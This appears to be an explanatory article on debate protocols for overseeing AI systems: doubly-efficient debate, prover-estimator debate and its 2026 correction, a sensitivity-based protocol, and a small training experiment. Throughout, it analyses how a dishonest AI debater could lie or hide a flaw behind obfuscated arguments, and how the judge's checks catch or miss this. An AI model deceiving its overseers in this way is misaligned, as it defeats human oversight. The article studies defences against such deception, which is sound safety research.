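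The protocol tolerates small errors in all of Alice's figures. But Bob can still win by pointing to a single large error, even in a step that barely affects the result.

### Twenty million answers for one step

The judge asks 192d² log 100 people about the disputed step. The proof's error bound shows that the logarithm is natural, so log 100 is about 4.6. With d = 150, the judge collects about 20 million answers.

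An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and halving the margin takes four times as many people. The judge needs a margin of 0.08 points, almost 40 times smaller, which takes well over a thousand times as many people.

The number of answers grows with the square of K. The table covers three programs, with K rounded to 1, 5 and 50. The first picks one public comment at random. The second is the contract program that asks 101 people about each passage. The third counts the supportive comments among a million that each divide people 52 to 48. Shifting every share by slightly more than 2 points would reverse the result, so this program's K for this question is a little under 50.

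| Program | K | d | Judge's cut-off | Answers needed for one disputed step | Answers needed to run the program without a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comment at random | 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 20 million | 1 |
| Contract of 1,000 passages | 5 | 750 | 1/3,000 | 500 million | 101,000 |
| Count of a million comments | 50 | 7,500 | 1/30,000 | 50 billion | 1 million |

In all three cases, the judge would do better to skip the debate and ask people directly. The first program only asks one person about one comment, so it doesn't need a debate. When the comments split 52 to 48, it returns yes only 52% of the time, which is too close to chance to settle the question.

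The judge's work doesn't grow with T when K is fixed, so debate saves work once a computation is long enough, which for K = 1 means more than 20 million human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this saving disappears if K grows as fast as √T. In their 2024 conference slides, they give an informal version of the theorem that leaves out K and claim that any problem a randomised program can solve needs only O(1) human judgements, but this is true only of programs whose K stays bounded.

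The authors did not try to make the constants small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and sharper error bound, would guarantee the same accuracy with about 3.3 million answers. But when people are evenly split, measuring their opinion this precisely with 98% confidence takes about 2 million answers, whichever bound the proof uses. A much smaller number would require a protocol that works with a rougher estimate.

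The honest debaters' constant is even larger because they need good estimates at every step, while the judge checks only one. They therefore use log(100T) in place of log 100. With K = 1 and a million steps, each debater draws about 80 million predicted answers per step. This is about 80 million times the work of running the program once, although the honest debaters still run in polynomial time. A model that could state the right share directly wouldn't have to draw samples, but its estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.08 percentage points.

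### The computer-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. It has the same d, cut-off and number of samples as the 2023 version.

The authors also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In both versions of the paper, they warn that the Lean proof has different constants and advise readers who are unsure to trust those. The figure of 20 million comes from the proof in the paper, so the computer has not checked it.

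According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean theorem shows that the protocol is correct and bounds how many questions each participant asks the oracle. Unlike the paper's theorem, it doesn't cover other computing steps or memory. It is slightly stronger in that K only has to hold for the input under debate, while the paper requires it to hold for every input to the program. For example, a program that counts comments can be robust when they split 70 to 30 but fragile when they split 50.1 to 49.9, and the Lean version allows a small K in the first case.

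The Lean protocol gets its randomness from an outside source instead of the two copies' numbers, and Bob has to accept or reject Alice's probability before the draw. The computer that runs the debate could supply the random numbers.

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". Irving formalized the theorem mainly to learn Lean 4. The formal proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but it can't show that people answer like independent random draws, that a real task has a small K, or that most people judge correctly.

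### When Alice supplies the solution

So far, everyone has known the program in advance. The paper's example is a researcher who wants a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes the plan:

- search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students;
- leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw;
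- keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks;
- combine the results with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study;
- look for the reasons why the studies' results differ.

The plan is the program and the literature is its input. People judge whether a flaw is "clear". Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob stops the debate there, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. With K = 1, the share would have to be within about 0.17 percentage points. If the search found 500 studies, people could judge all 500 with far fewer human judgements than it would take to settle that one dispute.

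In a second version of the example, the researcher only asks the question. Alice has to produce a plan, justify each part of it, and carry it out. Her plan and its justification together form a witness, like the short proof of a "yes" in NP. The program that everyone knows now checks whether each part of the plan and its justification are clearly correct, and then carries out the plan. After Alice hands over the witness, the debate proceeds as before, with the witness as part of the input.

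The results extend to NP with an oracle if people's answers are fixed, and to MA with an oracle if they are random. The bounds are essentially the same as before, with T now the time needed to check the witness. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes two main kinds of problem that debate should handle: carrying out a known program, and searching for a solution that such a program can check. The paper calls the second kind arguably the most important for safety, because it includes cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that the plan will work.

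The time limit on the honest debaters does not include finding the witness, which may take far longer. If Alice claims that the 2048-bit number from the factoring debate has a 1024-bit factor, her witness is that factor, and the limit covers only the division that checks it. If she can't find the factor, she loses even if her claim is true, so a win for Bob may mean only that she had no witness.

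Bob doesn't have this problem. When the answer is "no", he waits for Alice's witness and checks it, which takes him about as long as defending a witness takes her.

The definition of a "yes" also favours Alice in the caffeine example. The answer counts as "yes" if at least one plan that passes the check leads to "yes". Two plans might both look sound to most people but lead to different answers about caffeine, perhaps because one requires six weeks of treatment and the other twelve. Alice can pick whichever plan supports her. Bob can dispute a step of it, but the protocol doesn't let him put forward the other plan, and he loses if every step would satisfy the raters.

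## 2025–2026: Prover-estimator debate and its corrected theorem

Doubly-efficient debate stops Alice from hiding a flaw, but it requires a lot of work from her. For a large change to a codebase, she would have to document every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any criticism Bob might make. Recursive debate requires much less work because the debaters expand only the subclaim in dispute, but Alice can again use obfuscated arguments to hide a flaw.

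Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, states the subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, she can't do this and gains nothing by lying.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who puts all of a program's logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer may not know either. Under the older rules, the reviewer had to pick a line to attack. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can instead assign low probabilities to the claims that the function works, and the programmer has to show that those probabilities are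 too low. An honest programmer can supply many tests that together make it likely the code is right, even if no single test proves much.

### One round

Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is "yes". A trusted source of randomness draws "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows.

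1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A simple rule, which everyone has accepted in advance, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. For example, the claim might be true if most of the subclaims are.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
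4. The random source draws an answer to every subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and the rule gives a result of 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's earlier probability, which may be negative. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

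In the last round, a person judges the claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last, so with d splits the first round's reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).

The random draw in step 4 tests whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. On average, Alice gains or loses the difference between his estimate for the claim and the value implied by his estimates for the subclaims.

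Suppose Alice claims that caffeine helps students learn, and the rule is that at least three of five studies must be sound. Four are sound and one is flawed, and Alice knows which. Let ρ be 2, with a single split. The opening reward is then worth 1/4, the round on the main claim has stakes of 1/2, and the round on a single study has stakes of 1.

| Bob's strategy | Alice's opening reward | Round on the claim | Round on one study | Total |
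|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the claim 60%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gives the claim 60%, then makes his estimates for the studies match | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

In the second row, Alice says that 60% is too low, and Bob's own estimates for the studies show that she is right. In the third, his estimates for the studies have to account for a 40% chance that the claim is false. Two of the four sound studies would have to be flawed to overturn the claim, so he gives a 20% chance that the first two are both flawed and a 20% chance that the other two are. This lowers his estimate that any one of the four is sound to 80%. Alice picks one and says that 80% is too low, and a person confirms that the study is sound.

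The general proof of completeness works the same way. When Bob misstates a claim, he can either correct himself at the next split and be penalized for the inconsistency, or pass the error down to the subclaims. Each split can shrink the error by at most a factor of ρ, while the stakes grow by the same factor, so delay doesn't help him. An honest Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even if Bob has unlimited computation.

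### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose Alice lies and splits a false claim into eight subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. As in the factoring debate, exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob has checked the claim by another method and gives it a 0% chance of being true, so Alice gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/8 chance of being false.

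Alice picks a subclaim to debate. Suppose the next round is the last. If she says that Bob's 7/8 is too low, she gains 1/8 seven times in eight and loses 7/8 one time in eight, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She can split the subclaim into eight again, but each part then has only a 1/64 chance of being false, and Bob can say so. He doesn't need to know where the flaw is, as long as Alice doesn't know either.

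Bob also has to say how the subclaims depend on each other. If he treated the eight subclaims as independent, each with a 7/8 chance of being true, the chance of all being true would be 34%, which contradicts the 0% he gave the whole claim. Alice would say that 0% was too low and collect the difference. He therefore needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Here there are 2^8, or 256, and the number doubles with each extra subclaim.

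If Alice knows which subclaim is false, she can gain from her own lie by picking that subclaim and saying that 7/8 is too high. She gains 7/8 when a person confirms that it is false. A reader asked what happens when only Alice knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the paper assumes two identical or similar models with the same heuristics. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her context or her reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

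### How the proof constructs Bob's estimates

Alice may have useful hunches even if she doesn't know exactly where the flaw is. Suppose that, across many training questions, Bob assigns 90% probability to claims about a certain software library, but only 70% of those claims are true. Alice can gain by saying "too high" whenever such a claim comes up. To stop her, Bob needs estimates that already account for every hunch she could use.

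The soundness proof fixes Alice's strategy and constructs such estimates with online gradient descent, a method that makes small corrections one after another.

1. Start with every combination of answers to the q subclaims equally likely.
2. Look for a test, meaning a short computation that can call Alice, whose average result differs by at least δ depending on whether it receives the true answers or answers drawn from Bob's estimates.
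3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

In the library example, the test is "does Alice say that Bob is too high?", and the correction lowers Bob's estimates for those claims.

The process has to end. By a standard theorem, Bob's average disadvantage compared with the true answers is at most a constant times 1/√T after T corrections. But every test in step 2 found a disadvantage of at least δ, so T can't exceed a constant divided by δ². That constant depends on the number of combinations, 2^q, but not on the length of the whole argument.

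When it ends, Alice can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth by at most δ on average. Her choices of direction and subclaim are themselves attempts to tell the two apart, so her expected gain in any round is at most 2δ. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had introduced almost the same standard in 2021 and called it outcome indistinguishability.

Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The proof uses the procedure only to show that a small circuit for Bob exists, with all the corrections built in. The theorem's compute figure covers running that circuit but excludes finding it. Training would have to find good estimates from the rewards alone.

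### What an honest argument needs

An honest Alice can win only with an argument that meets two conditions.

A is the set of strategies available to Alice, such as all neural networks of a given size. An argument is **A-provable** if a single strategy in A correctly answers the original question, every subclaim and every question at the bottom level. Alice doesn't have to write out all these answers, but she must be able to give any of them on request.

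Irving explained in a reply to a reader that, without the condition, Alice could rewrite her argument as algebra that spreads any error over many subclaims. Every claim would then have plenty of independent evidence, but she couldn't compute the values she was supposed to defend.

**Stability** means that small errors about the subclaims cause only limited error in the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if, however Bob links the subclaims, his probability for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth whenever his probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. The number ρ equals the split's fractional block sensitivity, an older measure from the theory of yes-or-no functions.

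For a majority vote in which two thirds of a large number of subclaims are true, ρ is about 4. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of the true subclaims fail. If each fails with probability ε, then on average a fraction ε of them fail, so the probability that at least a quarter fail together is at most 4ε.

| Rule for five subclaims | Subclaims that are true | Failures needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ |
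|---|---|---|---|
| At least three must be true | 5 | 3 | 5/3 |
| At least three must be true | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| At least three must be true | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All must be true | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Both conditions apply only to an honest Alice. The soundness guarantee holds even if a dishonest Alice uses an unstable split or subclaims she can't answer.

### The theorem and its cost

The version of July 2026 makes two promises.

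- **Completeness:** if the argument is A-provable for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions, and ρ-stable for at least that fraction too, then there is an Alice in A who can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. This holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions.
- **Soundness:** for every Alice in A and every η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. His circuit has size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), and each gate may call Alice.

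The terms in Bob's cost come from the gradient descent. Learning the probabilities of 2^q combinations takes a circuit whose size grows like 2^(2q)/δ², and outputting all of them multiplies that by another 2^q. Each test takes about nq steps. The errors from all the rounds must total at most η, so δ is η/(2d + 1), which gives the factor d²/η².

An Alice who is always right can earn 1/ρ^(d+1), while one who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/ρ^(d+1) + η. If η is too large, the second Alice may earn as much as the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore set η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and show that, once training settles, Alice gets less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrong, which is less than 5% when ε = 1%.

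Substituting this value of η gives Bob a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2(d+1)) / ε²).

This is polynomial if q and ρ are fixed and d grows like log n. For example, with ρ = 2 and d = log₂ n, the factor ρ^(2d) is n².

Bob's circuit is large even for a small argument. With five subclaims at each split, ρ = 2, ten splits, an input of 1,000 bits and ε = 1%, it has about 7 × 10^20 gates if the hidden constant is 1. It then grows as follows.

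| Change | Bob's circuit grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Halve ε | 4 |
| Eleven splits instead of ten | about 5 |
| Six subclaims at each split instead of five | about 10 |
| ρ = 3 instead of 2 | about 7,500 |

This argument has only 5^10, or about 10 million, claims at the bottom level, so Bob could check them all with far less work. Each extra level of splits multiplies the number of claims by q and the size of Bob's circuit by a little more than ρ². The bound can therefore be lower than the work of a full check only if ρ² is smaller than q and the argument is deep enough. With these numbers, the argument would need about 180 levels.

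Splitting each claim into more subclaims doesn't help, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. For a majority vote over 99 published papers, that factor alone is about 10^89. The theorem treats q as a constant for this reason. The bound is an upper limit, so a trained network might produce good estimates with much less computation than the circuit in the proof.

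| | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|
| Problems covered | Those where both "yes" and "no" have proofs that people could check, and the honest argument is stable and A-provable |
| Honest Alice's cost | One strategy in A that can answer any subclaim |
| Honest Bob's cost | O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), with calls to Alice |
| Permitted opponent | Any Bob against an honest Alice; any Alice in A against an honest Bob |
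| Judge's cost | One human judgement per debate, plus applying the rule at each split |

### True arguments that lose

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all five of its subclaims, and all five are true. With ρ still set at 2 and a single split, Bob can give the conclusion a probability of 0% and say that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 80%. Alice loses the opening reward of 0.25 and gains only 0.20 in the last round, so Bob profits from lying.

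Each further split worsens the problem because it divides Bob's error by five but only doubles the stakes. After ten splits, Alice earns about 1 in 10 million, whereas an honest Bob would have given her 1 in 2,048. Setting ρ to 5 would restore the guarantee, but in the earlier example this makes Bob's circuit about 570 million times larger.

Bob plays exactly as he did against the obfuscated argument, where one subclaim really was false. A long mathematical proof can fail for the same reason, since one wrong step may ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people make fuzzy judgements. They compare it to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see how much the conclusion changes.

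The 2025 preprint proposed making delicate arguments stable by having Alice gather many independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement and take a majority vote. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this separately. If three studies share a flawed data set, a vote among them may strongly support a wrong answer.

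Majority voting on the evidence for each step doesn't help under the 2026 version's definition of stability, because Bob may claim that several pieces of evidence fail together. If a conclusion needs five steps, ρ is 5. If each step instead rests on a majority of three pieces of evidence, Bob has to make two of the three fail, and ρ rises to 7.5. Alice needs a conclusion that still holds when some of its steps fail, which adding evidence for each step doesn't provide.

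### Average-case guarantees and the order of play

The soundness guarantee covers Alice's average payoff over many questions, but not her payoff on each one. Suppose neither debater can tell 100 questions apart, and the answer to 70 of them is "yes". Bob can say 70% every time, and Alice can't gain on average by disputing it. But his estimate doesn't help the judge decide any particular question.

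Developers could still use the average payoff to check training. If Bob is playing close to his best and Alice earns close to 1/ρ^(d+1), she must be answering most questions correctly. If she earns less, she may be lying, her honest arguments may be unstable, or she may not know the answers to her own subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds on every question.

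Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, because the proof builds his estimates by running one particular Alice. A different Alice may be able to exploit those estimates. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. Alice leads because her honest strategy, which is to answer truthfully and attack Bob's worst estimate, works against any Bob.

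In training, Bob would have to adapt each time Alice changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for every update to her. Li and colleagues consider this kind of training much less stable and tractable than training in a game where honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the opponent does.

### The 2026 correction

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The new version uses marginal probabilities, the overall probability of each subclaim.

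The difference matters when Bob claims that failures are correlated. Suppose 66 of 99 studies are sound, and the conclusion requires a majority to be sound. Bob says there is a 1% chance that all 99 are flawed, and otherwise tells the truth. His marginal probability for each sound study and his probability for the conclusion are both 99%, one point too low. But given that one sound study turned out flawed, he says the next sound study is certainly flawed too, which is off by 100 points.

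The old definition didn't apply to this Bob because it covered only a Bob whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth. If each of the 66 sound studies really had at most a 1% chance of failing, regardless of whether the others failed, the majority would almost never change. Errors could therefore shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion, and the preprint required them to shrink by half. Under the new definition, ρ can't be below 1 for any split that could go wrong, because Bob can always make the necessary subclaims fail together.

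| | 2025 preprint | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of stability | Conditional probabilities | Marginal probabilities |
| Value of ρ | 1/2 | 1 or more |
| Honest Alice's expected payoff | At least (1 − ε)/n | At least 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Bob's circuit | O(q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²) | O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) |
| Alice's correct answers at equilibrium | More than 1 − 4ε | More than 1 − 5ε |

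The preprint claimed that debate would take polynomially less work than checking all n^c steps of a written argument. In the corrected theorem, any reduction in work depends on ρ and on the shape of the argument, as the ten-split example showed.

### Criticism and replies

Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, was "really impressed by the technical work" but thought the paper's title was a bit misleading. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes argued that the result should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. The 2020 question was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the original 2020 post.

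Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. According to the post, the paper offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, thought the news should matter more to people who hadn't realised that obfuscation could be confined to completeness. The new protocol prevents a dishonest debater from winning by obfuscating, but honest debaters may fail to win if their arguments are unstable.

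One of Barnes's two remaining hopes was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for anything they know. The honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations to appeal to.

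The other hope is a protocol that detects when debaters would know which branch contains a flaw if there were one. For instance, mathematicians can often judge a proposed lemma quickly, even if its full proof is long. Such a protocol could accept some long, delicate arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

Barnes also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. That was true of the 2025 definition, but the corrected theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so it no longer excludes these arguments outright. If all q subclaims must be true, however, ρ equals q and Bob's circuit grows by more than q² with each level, so he would do better to check the whole argument.

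Pfau suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

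Another reader asked about systematic bias in human judgments. If people always rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable, Alice can word her subclaims to exploit this. Bob would then have to disagree with the human judge or contradict his own earlier estimates, and he would lose either way. Irving acknowledged that this is a big issue, since debate can at best match the result of full human checking.

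In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. Both debaters were copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and they argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration did not reliably improve. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

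A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. Neither the stability condition nor A-provability is likely to hold for such arguments. The estimator also learned directly from the judge's labels on subclaims instead of from the debate's rewards, as the protocol requires.

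Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, which they call structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't show which it is, because they list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among its limitations. The experiment also didn't include any deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

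## October 2026: Checking cost set by the sensitivity of the argument

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to estimate the probability of every combination of answers, and his circuit in the proof can be larger than the argument he is checking. Li and colleagues, three of whom had found and fixed the error in the prover-estimator theorem, give Bob a simpler task. He works out how strongly the conclusion depends on each of Alice's subclaims, without needing to know which are true, and then picks one at random.

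### One round

Suppose an AI agent has finished a social science research project, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed in advance that such a claim holds if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. Each round goes as follows.

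1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. Under the agreed rule, her answers must lead to the answer she has already given for the current claim. Otherwise, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. If it is within the limit, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim.

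After d splits, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so the claim is false. Alice has to say that at least 50 do, and she can choose how far to exaggerate.

| Papers Alice says are supportive | False answers among them | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
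| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

If she tells only one lie, Bob will probably miss it, but her argument will be too sensitive to pass the check. To pass, she has to tell more lies, which makes Bob more likely to pick one. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she has to claim at least 66 papers, because 65 would give a sensitivity of 4.06.

The agreed rule must also stop Alice from choosing a misleading set of subclaims. If there were 300 papers and she listed only the 99 most favourable, her answers could all be true and her conclusion still false. In the definition of Li and colleagues, the rule can reject a split, and correct answers to any split it accepts must give the right conclusion. Alice loses if the rule rejects her split.

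### Fractional block sensitivity

Let f be the agreed rule and z the list of Alice's answers. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if changing all the answers in it changes the conclusion f(z). In the example with 66 supportive papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, because changing those answers leaves only 49 supportive papers.

The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B):

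fbs(f, z) = max Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i total at most 1.

The dual is a second linear program with the same solution. It puts a weight t(i) on each subclaim instead:

fbs(f, z) = min Σ t(i), where every t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it total at least 1.

The dual gives each subclaim i a weight t(i) and minimizes the total weight, while requiring any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion to weigh at least 1. Bob picks subclaim i with probability t(i) divided by the total weight.

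Any weights that satisfy the first program's constraints give a lower bound on the sensitivity, and any that satisfy the dual's constraints give an upper bound. If the two bounds agree, they equal the sensitivity. This is enough to solve three cases by hand.

- **All q subclaims must be true, and all are.** One error overturns the conclusion, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. A weight of 1 on each of these blocks gives a total of q, and so does a weight of 1 on each subclaim. The sensitivity is q.
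- **A majority of 99 must be true, and 66 are.** Any set of errors that overturns the conclusion includes at least 17 of the 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each of them satisfies the dual. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the first program, we can divide a weight of 66/17 equally among all sets of 17 from the 66. Each subclaim is in 17/66 of those sets, so the sets containing it have a total weight of exactly 1.
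- **A majority of 99 must be true, and 50 are.** An error in any one of the 50 overturns the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 50. The other 49 subclaims get no weight, because correcting an error there could only strengthen Alice's case.

Bob's probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose a claim holds if a data set is genuine and at least three of five analyses agree, and Alice says that the data set is genuine and all five agree. The dual puts a weight of 1 on the data set and 1/3 on each analysis, for a total of 8/3, so Bob picks the data set with probability 3/8 and each analysis with probability 1/8. He then has a 3/8 chance of picking the data set if it is fake, and the same chance of picking a disagreeing analysis if three of them disagree. If he picked all six subclaims with equal probability, his chance of picking a fake data set would be only 1/6.

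The measure is older than its use in debate. Avishay Tal introduced it to study how many input bits an algorithm must read, as did Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), independently, in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, place it between the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap and the smallest number of inputs that prove the output. With 66 supportive papers, at most three blocks of 17 fit without overlapping, and it takes 50 papers to prove a majority, so the sensitivity of 3.9 is much closer to the lower figure.

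Kulkarni and Tal also report that it equals, up to a constant factor, a measure Aaronson studied in *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (2002). This is the number of parts of an input a checker has to read, on average, to always accept that input and reject any input with a different output at least half the time. In the example, proving the claim outright takes 50 papers, but this kind of check needs only three. If 17 of the 66 answers are false, three papers chosen at random include one with a false answer about 60% of the time.

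### Why repeated debates expose a lie

Suppose Alice answered the current claim wrongly and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

B can't be empty, because correct answers to all the subclaims would give the correct conclusion. Correcting every answer in B would change Alice's conclusion, so B is a sensitive block and its weights total at least 1. All the weights total at most ρ, because her split passed the sensitivity check. So Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another wrong answer.

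The same argument applies at every split. With probability at least 1/ρ^d, Alice is still defending a wrong answer when the debate reaches a person, and she loses. If she fails a check along the way, she loses sooner.

For three splits with a sensitivity of 66/17, ρ^d is about 58.5, so a lying Alice may win a single debate 98.3% of the time. To expose her, the judge repeats the debate and rejects her answer if she loses even once. After r runs, her lie goes undetected with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^r, which is less than e^(−r/ρ^d). If r is a constant multiple of ρ^d log n, this bound shrinks like an inverse power of n.

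In the example, 268 runs expose a lie with 99% probability. Each run needs one human judgement, while the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

The saving grows with the size of the tree. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims with a sensitivity of 66/17, a tree with N claims at the bottom needs about N^0.3 runs, ignoring the log factor. If every subclaim must be true, ρ equals q, and the number of runs is at least N.

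Li and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off, because a higher limit allows more sensitive arguments but requires more computation to verify them. With three splits, ρ^d is 64 for a limit of 4 and 1,000 for a limit of 10. A limit of 50 would allow the bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, but it would raise ρ^d to 125,000.

The limit also has to be high enough for the most sensitive split in an honest argument. Suppose one split has a sensitivity of 50 and the other two have sensitivities of 2. Their product is 200, but a limit of 50 per split would let a liar use 50 at all three. Designers could avoid this by limiting the product of the sensitivities along the path to 200, and the same proof would then give Bob a 1 in 200 chance per run.

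### What an honest Alice must know

An honest Alice wins every run if she has a tree of subclaims in which she can produce the subclaims of any claim and answer any claim correctly, and every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ.

If producing one split takes her time a and answering one claim takes time b, a run takes her O(d(a + qb)) time. In the example with 99 papers, she makes three splits and answers 297 subclaims per run. She doesn't know in advance which path Bob will take, so she must be able to answer any of the tree's 980,200 claims. If some are intractable, she may have to give a wrong answer and lose even though her main claim is true.

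The protocol therefore doesn't help an expert who has reached the right answer by intuition and can't defend the steps. It also tolerates few mistakes. If an honest Alice is wrong about 1% of the bottom-level claims that Bob reaches, she gets through 268 runs without a loss only about 7% of the time. The judge could allow some losses, but would then need roughly 3,000 runs to tell her 1% loss rate reliably from a liar's 1.7%. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Alice is always right and that people always give the same answer to the same question.

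Alice loses the obfuscated factoring argument at the first split, before Bob has to choose an interval. All eight of her claims about the intervals had to be true, so the sensitivity is 8, which is over the limit of 4. She would lose in the same way if she used the same intervals for a number that really was prime.

Alice could make a less sensitive argument with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses a number called a base. A prime passes for every base, while an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of them. The judge could draw 99 bases at random and count x as prime if it passes for most of them. This rule gives a wrong answer less than once in a million times. For a prime, all 99 subclaims, one for each base, are true and the sensitivity is just under 2. Alice can answer each subclaim with a short calculation.

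### What Bob must compute

In the majority examples, Bob can work out the weights by symmetry. For a general rule, he may have to consider every set of subclaims that could overturn the conclusion. There are at most 31 sets with five subclaims and about a million with 20, which a computer can handle, but with 99 there are about 6 × 10^29, which is too many to check.

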